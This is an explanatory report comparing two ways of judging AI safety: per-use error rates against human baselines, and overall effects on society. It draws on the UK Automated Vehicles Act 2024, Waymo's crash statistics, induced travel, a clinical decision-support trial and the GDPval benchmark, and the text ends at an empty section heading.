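# Judging AI safety by error rate per use or by its overall effect on society

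## Two questions about whether an AI system is safe

There are two common ways to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe. One compares the system's rate of harmful errors per use with the human rate for the same task. The other compares what happens to a whole population once the system is in wide use with what would have happened without it. The two methods can give opposite answers because people change what they do when a machine takes over a task, and counting the machine's errors does not measure that change.

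British law addresses both questions. Section 2(2) of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* governs the principles by which the Secretary of State for Transport will judge whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough for the road. Paragraph (a) requires the vehicles' safety to be "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". Paragraph (b) requires their use to make road safety in Great Britain better "than it would otherwise be". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles before the Secretary of State can authorise any vehicle. The law firm CMS expects the authorisation regime to start in the second half of 2027, according to its article *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

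A self-driving fleet can pass the human-driver test and still fail the road-safety test. In a made-up region, drivers cover 1,000 million miles a year and have one injury crash per million miles, or 1,000 crashes. The careful and competent drivers among them have 0.8 per million. A self-driving fleet with a rate of 0.6, lower than even the careful drivers' rate, replaces 200 million miles of human driving. Because the rides are cheap, people also use the fleet for 400 million miles of trips they would otherwise have made by train or not at all. The remaining 800 million miles of human driving produce 800 crashes and the fleet's 600 million miles produce 360, which brings the region's total to 1,160 injury crashes a year, up from 1,000.

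Whether that fails paragraph (b) depends on what "road safety" means, which section 2 doesn't define. Crashes fell from 1 to about 0.83 per million miles, which is an improvement if road safety means the crash rate, but not if it means the number of people injured. A different response to the fleet can make the roads worse on either reading. Suppose the fleet adds no trips, but people who now drive less often also drive worse. The fleet has 120 crashes on its 200 million miles, and if the human crash rate on the other 800 million rises by more than 10 per cent, the region has more crashes than before, both in total and per mile.

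A fleet can also fail the human-driver test and still reduce the total number of crashes. A fleet with 0.9 crashes per million miles would fail, but if it replaced 200 million miles of ordinary driving each year and changed nothing else, the region would have 20 fewer crashes a year.

### How the Act came to hold both tests

The Bill that the House of Lords took up contained only the road-safety test. Lord Tunnicliffe, a Labour peer who had run a railway, thought this too weak. His speech of January 2024, in Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), drew on three options from the Law Commissions, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, for how safe a self-driving car should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Tunnicliffe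 thought the government had chosen the last option, and pointed out that the average includes drunk, drowsy and disqualified drivers. The minister, Lord Davies of Gower, replied that this was a misunderstanding.

The comparison in the Bill was between the country with these vehicles and the country without them, and the wording did not name any driver. That comparison includes drunk drivers, since they would be on the road, whereas a careful-driver standard leaves them out.

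Tunnicliffe's remedy was Amendment 9 in the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Amendments* for the committee stage. It kept the word "better" but compared the roads with how they would be if careful and competent people drove the same vehicles. This removes the population question, because any extra travel appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. In the made-up region, careful humans driving the fleet's 600 million miles would have 480 crashes, compared with the fleet's 360. The fleet would therefore get credit for preventing 120 crashes, even though the region has 160 more crashes than before.

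He did have a good argument for a human standard. He told the Lords that these vehicles will kill people, and that when one of them kills a toddler, somebody will have to face the mother. That person could at least tell her that a careful driver would have hit the child too, which is a better answer than a fall in national casualties. Davies objected that setting such a strict target so early could hold back vehicles that would already make the roads safer. The fleet with 0.9 crashes per million miles is an example.

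By February the government had changed its mind. Its Amendment 3, in the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Amendments* for the report stage, added the human-driver test and kept the road-safety test. Lord Berkeley, another Labour peer, proposed letting ministers adopt "a quantified measure of the risk per mile travelled". Davies rejected the proposal. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 12 contributions to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Ministerial Extracts Only)*, he followed the Law Commissions in holding that public acceptance decides what counts as safe, and that a purely statistical definition would contradict this. Berkeley withdrew his amendment.

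So the Act calls for both results, but *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, assumes that vehicles which meet the human-driver test will also improve road safety.

### Terms

The *per-use error rate* is the number of harmful errors divided by the number of uses. A use may be a mile for a car, a diagnosis for a medical system or a conversation for a chatbot. The *human baseline* is the error rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions. A *per-use comparison* judges the system by its error rate relative to this baseline, as Waymo does with its driverless cars' crashes per mile. The result can depend on which people the baseline includes. For example, the fleet with 0.9 crashes per million miles passes when compared with the average driver but fails when compared with the careful one.

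*Exposure* is the total use over which errors can occur. A system with a low error rate can cause more harm than one with a high error rate if its exposure is much larger.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the system. Nobody gets to observe it once the system is there, so it always takes some estimating. The *overall effect* is the difference in total outcomes between a population where the system is deployed and the same population without it. For crashes in the made-up region, it comes to

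overall effect = (fleet miles × fleet rate + remaining human miles × their new rate) − (original human miles × original rate)

or (600 × 0.6 + 800 × 1.0) − (1,000 × 1.0) = 160 more crashes a year. A per-use comparison supplies the fleet's rate and a human rate to put next to it. The fleet's mileage, the miles people still drive and how well they drive them all depend on how people respond to the fleet. Crashes are only one outcome, too. A full account would include the people who could not drive before and can now get to work.

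A total also may not show who is harmed. Cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders told the Law Commissions that self-driving vehicles should not put any group at greater risk, even if they saved lives overall. Tunnicliffe, who quoted the passage, said that transport policy rarely meets this standard, since almost any scheme has winners and losers. Anyone who estimates an overall effect therefore has to decide whether to report a single total or separate figures for different groups.

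A *second-order effect* arises from how people and institutions respond to the system, not from a single output. The made-up region has two such effects. The 400 million miles of new trips are *induced use*, which is extra use that occurs because the system makes an activity easier, cheaper or safer. The loss of practice among human drivers is *deskilling*, which means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a system does the task.

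### Orders of effect

The practice of numbering effects in this way is older than modern AI. In the late 1960s, American scholars and officials began looking for a method by which Congress could foresee the consequences of new technologies, which they called technology assessment. In *The Assessment of Technology*, the physicist Harvey Brooks (1970) explained that the market would not do this because people who decide to adopt a technology consider the benefits to themselves or those they represent, and often have neither the incentive nor the authority to consider its effects on everyone else. Alan Porter recalled in *Technology Assessment* (1995) that opponents feared assessment would turn into "technology arrestment". Congress still created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the National Science Foundation, a federal funder of research, paid for about two dozen assessments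 and related studies in the following years.

Joseph Coates, who led the foundation's programme, gave technology assessment its standard definition in 1976. He defined it as policy studies of a technology's effects on society, with emphasis on consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed", as quoted in *Technology Assessment*, a history by the International Association for Impact Assessment. The field was already studying computers by 1971, when MITRE, an American research organisation, produced *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, a pilot study that looked for the "second level and tertiary consequences" of computer networks.

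Coates also traced the effects of television through six orders, in a sequence from 1971 that Porter adapted. People gain a source of entertainment at home. They stay in more instead of going to the clubs and bars where they would have met their neighbours. Neighbours then know each other less well, and find it hard to unite over common problems. Cut off from the people around them, family members depend on each other for most of their psychological needs. Some husbands and wives cannot meet these demands, and they divorce.

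Porter called this "semi-serious" and noted that Coates's companion pieces on the car and the refrigerator also end in divorce. A method that can link a refrigerator to divorce can probably link anything to anything. Long chains are also fragile. If each of the five steps after the first has a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain has a chance of about 17 per cent. The early links are easier to test. A researcher can find out whether people with a television go out less by comparing them with similar people without one. The chain has no such comparison group at any step, so it can suggest effects to look for but can't estimate them.

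*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applies the same vocabulary to AI evaluation. It defines first-order effects as a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects as longer-term impacts that may follow its deployment, and third-order effects as broader changes that may come from AI's role in society. If a chatbot writes essays, a false statement in an essay would be a first-order effect. A second-order effect would be students no longer learning to draft, and a third-order effect would be universities no longer using essays to examine students. The paper also matches four kinds of evaluation to the orders of effect they can assess.

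| Kind of evaluation | Orders of effect | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking: fixed test items, run on the system by computer | First | How often does the system give the most accurate answer? |
| Testing and evaluation: by computer, in the laboratory and in real settings | First and second | Do users get any value from automatic summaries? |
| Verification and validation: checks against specifications and claims, in the same three settings | First and second | Does the system classify material as its vendor claims? |
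| Programme evaluation: studies of usefulness in the laboratory and in real settings | Second and third | Do AI assistants improve the quality of work? |

The mapping in this position paper is based on argument, not on a trial of the four methods. Its case against relying on benchmarks is still strong. The usual benchmark has no users, so it cannot show whether people would misunderstand an answer, trust it too much or act on it unwisely. Schwartz and colleagues caution that even feedback from thousands of users does not automatically add up to knowledge about the workforce or democracy.

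The second and third orders are hard to tell apart, and the paper's abstract uses "second-order" for any long-term consequence of real-world use. From here on, this report uses the term for both, but classifies effects by their cause rather than by how long they take to appear. If doctors who rely on a system become worse at finding tumours themselves, that is a second-order effect, even if it shows within months. A patient's death five years after the system misses a tumour does not count as one, because it results from a single output.

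### Where the two approaches part

A per-use error rate covers only what happens when the system is used, while the overall effect includes everyone in the population, even people who never go near the system. If an out-of-practice human driver knocks down a pedestrian, the accident does not appear in the self-driving fleet's record, because no self-driving vehicle was involved.

The two questions also differ in what they hold fixed. Comparing 0.6 crashes per million miles with 0.8 means imagining the same miles with a different driver, which is the comparison Amendment 9 described in legal language. It assumes that behaviour and the amount of use stay the same. The overall effect includes changes in both, so it is the better guide to how many people get hurt. It is also much harder to establish, because the evidence has to include a credible stand-in for the population without the system.

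An error rate can be calculated once a system has been used enough times, but the system's overall effect on society takes longer to measure because people and institutions may take years to adjust. During the committee stage, Lord Liddle, a Labour peer, proposed that a minister should report on how the Act had affected the public's driving skills between nine and ten years after it passed. That interval is sensible for a question about skills, but the official who authorises the first vehicles will need an answer long before then.

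## How an error rate per use is measured and compared with people

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers and updates the result every few months. On its safety website, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Calculating such a figure requires a count of crashes, a count of miles and a good deal of work to estimate the rate for human drivers, because the records of human driving are much worse.

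### Counting crashes and miles

The crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required since 2021 from companies that run automated vehicles. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, which hardly any human driver would report to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on outcomes that are harder to overlook: any injury, an airbag going off, and a serious injury or death, which it checks against police reports. It counts these regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside its car.

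The comparison between robotaxis and human drivers uses crashed vehicles per mile, because crashes per mile would make robotaxis look worse than they are. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash, and the human total includes both cars' miles. When a Waymo and a human driver collide, that is also one crash, but the company's total includes only the Waymo's miles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drove exactly like everyone else would also have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and comparing that with the 1.9 would make it seem about three-quarters worse than people.

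No national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, and its total includes miles with nobody in the car. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, collected crash reports from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections. This method needs no mileage data, so it covers every company that files crash reports, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash twice as often as people do.

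### Building the human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, since its own figures cover surface streets. It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their city average is 3. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, people with the same split would average 5, so the robotaxis' rate should be compared with 5 rather than 3.

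Police records also miss many crashes by human drivers. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the true number about 47 per cent higher than the police count. Waymo corrects for this in the any-injury outcome. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries because it has no good estimate of how many of those crashes the police miss. Any missed crashes make the human record look better than it is.

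To deal with under-reporting, Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each automated crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower overall and 81 per cent lower for injury crashes. The judgements are subjective, but the coders counted every "maybe" as a yes, which would raise Waymo's rate.

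Waymo and the IIHS both find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but their human benchmarks differ widely. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is about 1.3. Under-reporting explains only a small part of this gap. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars spend most time. Waymo's method gives a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes and the IIHS method about 75 per cent. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, including those that only damaged property, the IIHS reduction is 35 per cent. It is therefore more certain that the cars crash less than how much less, and a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which streets the human benchmark covers.

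### The result and its uncertainty

Waymo's results for its five cities, Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, were as follows through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
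| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The reduction is one minus the ratio of the two rates. For serious injuries, the published figures imply 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of about 95 per cent. A count that small could easily have been different by luck. If crashes occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, and a count of 3 is consistent at 95 per cent confidence with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction could therefore be about 85 to 99 per cent. The any-injury reduction is based on about 183 crashes, so its interval is narrower, roughly 79 to 85 per cent.

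These intervals account only for chance, not for bias in the benchmark, which more miles of driving won't fix. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if people's true injury rate on its routes were less than a fifth of the estimate.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 7.1 million miles up to October 2023 and shows a rate of crashes causing any injury 85 per cent lower than the human benchmark. Its successor in the same journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, was *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which extended the record to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This pattern also holds in the latest data, in which Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this kind where human drivers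 would have had 404.

Waymo's advantage is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes where people would have had 169. A careful driver has little control over being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than people did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often, and the 40 per cent difference could be due to chance.

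Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference. It depends mainly on how many events the study would expect to see, so the same mileage can be enough to compare injuries but far too little to compare deaths. For example, in June, Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Waymo's website lists this as a 100 per cent reduction. That figure is arithmetically correct, but it is very weak evidence that the fleet is safer, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had no serious crashes about 30 per cent of the time.

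### The rule of three

Even a record with no errors gives an upper limit on the true error rate. If the chance of an error is *p* per use, the chance of *n* uses without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. So if a system has had no errors in *n* uses, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

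If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 test conversations, its true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need 3 million conversations, all typical of real use, with no dangerous answers.

The rule also shows that an early driverless record provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, which puts its rate below about 6 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers in their data was 2.2. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower.

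### The dispute over deaths

In January 2026, the transport writer Zipper reported in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. The Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman told him that miles per death is "the most accurate measure of safety that we have". By that measure, Waymo looks worse than American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles for every death.

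That is a rate of 1.6 per 100 million miles for Waymo and 1.25 for people. But two events are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 over the same distance, so the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo might be killing people at anywhere from a sixth of the human rate to more than four times it. Raifman himself agreed that the company had not driven enough miles to support clear conclusions.

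The two rates also count different things. The human figure is deaths per mile on all American roads, including freeways, while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes involving a Waymo on city streets. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities, away from freeways, had 4,895 fatal crash involvements over 222 billion miles, which gives the rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles cited above. At that rate, 127 million miles would bring 2.8 involvements, and Waymo had 2. Waymo's rate is therefore 26 per cent higher than the human rate in Raifman's comparison and 29 per cent lower in this one, but two crashes are too few for either difference to be meaningful yet.

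The count of fatal crashes has since gone up. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. If that was the third fatal crash in roughly 300 million miles, the rate is 1 per 100 million, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.9 that still includes both human figures. The case also shows that the count is crude, since another car had already hit the man before the Waymo was involved.

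Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison of death rates will take around 2 billion miles. The arithmetic supports his estimate. Human drivers would be expected to have 25 deaths over that distance at the national rate. A fleet half as deadly would have about 12, with an uncertainty interval of 6 to 21, which excludes 25.

Waymo accepts that it cannot draw conclusions about deaths alone, and for now groups them with serious injuries. Zipper objects that data on serious injuries are more often incomplete. Grouping them is a reasonable way to gain statistical power, but it assumes that deaths and serious injuries fall together, and they may not. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash deadlier.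 Of the 33 occupied Waymos in the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 5 had at least one occupant not wearing a seat belt.

### Other objections to Waymo's comparison

Liu told Zipper that Waymo's miles are not "apples to apples" with anyone else's, because its cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo partly addresses this by excluding freeways and weighting by location. But in the IIHS data, which also exclude freeways, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 or below, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody can correct for this difference directly, because human mileage by speed limit isn't published. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, which may put Waymo at a disadvantage. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in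 the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

Koopman argues that empty cars make Waymo's injury rate look better than its driving. In California about half of Waymo's miles have no passenger. A human taxi always carries its driver and, he assumes, carries a passenger half the time, so on average it has three times as many people on board as a robotaxi. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to the robotaxi's occupants even if it drove no better. The IIHS crash data partly support him, since 81 per cent of crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was inside. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to everyone outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. The reduction in airbag deployments is 82 per cent, the same as for injuries, so empty seats can't explain most of the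 advantage.

The use of remote human helpers raises an objection that is harder to answer with crash data. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company cannot call its car safe without describing the "human babysitting" behind it. Waymo points to an outside audit by the German firm TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance follows industry practice. That finding is reassuring about procedure, but it doesn't show how often the helpers prevent a crash. The measured crash rate is for the software and its helpers together, so it might no longer apply if the company later had each helper look after more cars. Stoppages of the whole fleet at once, such as the one during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, are a separate problem.

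The software also changes every few weeks or months while the miles keep adding up. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because an old record doesn't show that new code is safe. Waymo says it tests each release before use and that splitting the miles weakens the statistics. Both are right, but the fleet is now big enough that measuring each quarter separately is a workable compromise. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, it added about 50 million miles. Subtracting Waymo's totals for the two dates gives 134 fewer injury crashes in that quarter than the roughly 160 that human drivers would have had, a reduction of 80 to 85 per cent. One quarter of data would be enough to reveal an update that doubled injury crashes, but not one that doubled deaths.

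Zipper also warns of induced use, which no improvement in the benchmark would capture.

### Clinics and office work

Medicine offers a human comparison group that Waymo lacks, one working in the same place, at the same time and with the same records. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it finds a possible mistake. The clinician makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. It compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, and independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

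Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Since both groups saw similar patients and the same physicians judged their records, the study needed no adjustment for location or under-reporting. However, the physicians graded what was in the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce the measured errors without changing the care. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards, so the lower error rate is not yet evidence of better health. This result doesn't rule out a benefit, since most patients in primary care get better anyway and the study had little power to detect a difference.

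Office work often has no agreed definition of an error, and OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) does not require one. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared an AI system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best system in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

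The last figure reflects graders' preferences, so it does not imply a 17 per cent error rate. A grader may prefer a document for its layout, or may choose one without noticing that it contains a false number. Losses also vary in severity. When experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they judged only about 3 per cent of its failures catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud. Those few failures matter more for judging safety than the overall score does, and a comparison with people would also need the rate at which the human experts made catastrophic mistakes.

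### Which people to compare with

Waymo's baseline includes all drivers on the road, even drunk and distracted ones, because the company wants to know how its service changes the present situation. Teoh and colleagues describe this as a comparison with how people do drive. They consider it just as legitimate to compare with how well people could drive, which is what the British Act's standard of a careful and competent driver does.

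Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers account for 10 per cent of miles and 40 per cent of injury crashes. These numbers are invented, but any group that crashes more than its share raises the average in the same way. Everyone else then has 60 per cent of the crashes on 90 per cent of the miles, a rate two-thirds of the average. A system that is 20 per cent better than the average driver would be 20 per cent worse than an attentive, sober one. Waymo's 82 per cent advantage would shrink only to 73 per cent. The choice of baseline therefore needs much more justification when the advantage is small.

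Waymo has modelled an attentive, unimpaired driver for its tests of collision avoidance, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It has used insurance claims from 25 million miles to compare itself with people in newer cars. Its rate of bodily injury claims was 92 per cent lower than that of all drivers and 90 per cent lower than that of drivers of recent models, so better vehicles explain little of the gap.

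Robotaxis can also be compared with professional drivers, since a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi or an Uber. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its comparison. More recently, Impact NYC found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. In his newsletter *Changing Lanes*, Miller says the claim about serious or fatal crashes is wrong. By its own count, Waymo has had three serious crashes in all, so any such ranking depends on very few events. It also depends on both fleets classifying injuries in the same way.

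The human baseline can also improve, so a benchmark from ten years ago makes a new system look better than it would in a comparison with people today. Penda's clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult. A fully automatic system that made 10 per cent fewer errors than unaided clinicians would do better than them, but a clinic that already used AI Consult would make more diagnostic errors after switching to it. Human driving is improving too, as automatic emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead.

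AI evaluations often compare systems with people badly. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found that many were too poorly designed or documented to support a claim that a system beats people. They ask researchers to name the population the baseline represents, recruit a large enough sample of it, give people and systems the same items under comparable conditions, and report the uncertainty for both. Otherwise, "human-level performance" can mean the average score of a few graduate students working quickly for low pay.

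### What the method does well

A per-use comparison is unusually easy to check. Waymo publishes the identification number of every crash it counts, the miles driven in each location and the benchmark data, so outsiders who distrust its choices can redo the comparison with different ones. Teoh and colleagues did so and found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. However, they had to trust Waymo's mileage figures, and they read crash reports by hand, which would be hard to keep doing as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says that current federal data could not support continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet. Mandatory mileage reports by month and place would fix much of this problem.

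An error rate per use also shows who has to act. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023, it was clear whose system was driving. California fined the company, which had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed it in 2024.

A developer can often correct an error long before it has enough data for a reliable error rate. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The error was clear without 2 billion miles of driving data, and a single change to the code could reach every car in the fleet.

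## How more use can offset a lower error rate

The made-up region had more crashes with a safer fleet because total harm is the product of two numbers:

total harm = error rate × exposure

In *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm*, Litman (2018) argued that road safety policy concentrates on the risk per mile and mostly ignores how many miles people drive. Seat-belt laws and campaigns against drink-driving make each mile safer. Policies that encourage people to drive more can undo some of that gain, and Litman objects that planners don't count the resulting crashes.

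### The break-even point

If a new system cuts the error rate by a fraction *x* and use then grows by a fraction *g*, total harm becomes (1 − *x*)(1 + *g*) times what it was. Harm has increased if that product is more than 1, which happens when

*g* > *x* / (1 − *x*)

| Fall in the error rate | Growth in use that cancels it | Use at the break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.1 times the original |
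| 20% | 25% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 100% | 2 times |
| 82% | 456% | 5.6 times |
| 95% | 1,900% | 20 times |

The increase in use needed to offset a lower error rate grows steeply as the rate falls, because it depends on the errors that remain. Going from a 90 to a 95 per cent reduction halves the remaining errors, so use can double before total harm returns to its previous level.

Geary and Danks's *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that increased driving could cancel the safety benefit of self-driving cars. Advocates promise fewer deaths per mile, but also that blind, elderly and disabled people will be able to travel freely and that commuters will be able to work or sleep on the way. These other benefits largely involve extra driving, which would offset some of the reduction in deaths. Geary and Danks illustrate this with round numbers close to the American ones: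 1 death per 100 million miles and 3 trillion miles a year, or 30,000 deaths. If self-driving cars cut the death rate by 10 per cent, they would save 3,000 lives a year if nothing else changed. But if driving also grew by 20 per cent, to 3.6 trillion miles, the new rate of 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would result in 32,400 deaths a year, 2,400 more than before.

They say this happens when use grows by a larger percentage than the rate falls. That is nearly right for small changes, since the true threshold in their example is 11 per cent rather than 10, but badly wrong for large ones. If the crash rate fell by 82 per cent and driving then grew by 82 per cent, only about a third of the original crashes would remain.

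Other published examples also use small improvements. Litman combined a 10 per cent lower crash rate with 12 per cent more travel, which raises total crashes by just under 1 per cent. Zipper combined 20 per cent safer cars with 30 per cent more driving, which raises crashes by 4 per cent. Waymo reports an injury crash rate 82 per cent lower, and driving would have to reach about 5.6 times its original level to cancel that reduction. Induced use will seldom cancel an advantage this large, though it can easily cancel a small one.

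The effect on deaths is less certain. Waymo has about 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles, compared with 2.2 for human drivers on similar roads. At those rates, total driving could slightly more than double before there were more fatal crashes than with human drivers. But Waymo's rate is based on about three crashes, and if its true rate is no lower than that of human drivers, any extra driving would add deaths.

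The formula also assumes that doubling traffic doubles crashes. The real increase may be larger, since about two-thirds of crashes that injure or kill someone involve more than one vehicle, and fuller roads give vehicles more chances to collide. Litman cites an estimate by Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006) that each 1 per cent of extra driving raises crash costs by 3.3 to 5.4 per cent in dense states such as California. If the same relation held for very large increases, traffic growth of 37 to 68 per cent would cancel an 82 per cent advantage. That stretches the estimate a long way, because it describes small changes in traffic among human drivers. Cars that are good at avoiding other people's mistakes should also add less danger than those drivers did. Still, the figure of 5.6 is probably too high for a crowded city.

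### Replaced miles, added miles and empty miles

While a system is still spreading, growth in use is measured against the human use it replaces, not against all use. In the made-up region, the fleet's crash rate was 40 per cent below the human rate, so the threshold is 67 per cent. The fleet replaced 200 million miles of human driving, so it could have added 133 million miles without raising the number of crashes. It added 400 million, and the 267 million miles above the threshold, at 0.6 crashes per million, account for the region's 160 extra crashes.

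Robotaxis add miles even when every passenger would otherwise have driven, because they drive empty between passengers. Waymo's cars covered 86 million miles in California between August 2023 and December 2025, and Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, found that only about 54 per cent of those miles had a passenger. The fleet therefore drives 1.87 miles for every passenger mile. If each passenger mile replaced a mile in the passenger's own car, an 82 per cent lower rate of injury crashes per mile would reduce the number of injury crashes by only 66 per cent, since 0.18 × 1.87 is about 0.34.

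The result is better if the passenger would have taken an Uber, since those cars also drive without passengers some of the time. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 per cent of Uber and Lyft miles have no paying passenger. At 40 per cent, a human-driven service covers 1.67 miles for each passenger mile, so the robotaxi adds only 12 per cent to the miles driven and injury crashes still fall by 80 per cent.

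The share of miles driven without a rider had been falling as the service grew, but it has recently risen. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that it rose from 41.1 per cent of Waymo's California miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9 per cent in the third. Waymo drove 18 per cent more miles but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas.

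In the same quarter, collisions fell from 291 to 201, counting any contact, however minor. That is 31 per cent fewer in total, 29 per cent fewer per ride and just over 40 per cent fewer per mile. The per-mile drop is the largest partly because the mileage includes the extra empty driving. All three figures are correct, but a rider and a resident of San Francisco would have reason to care about different ones.

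### How much more people travel

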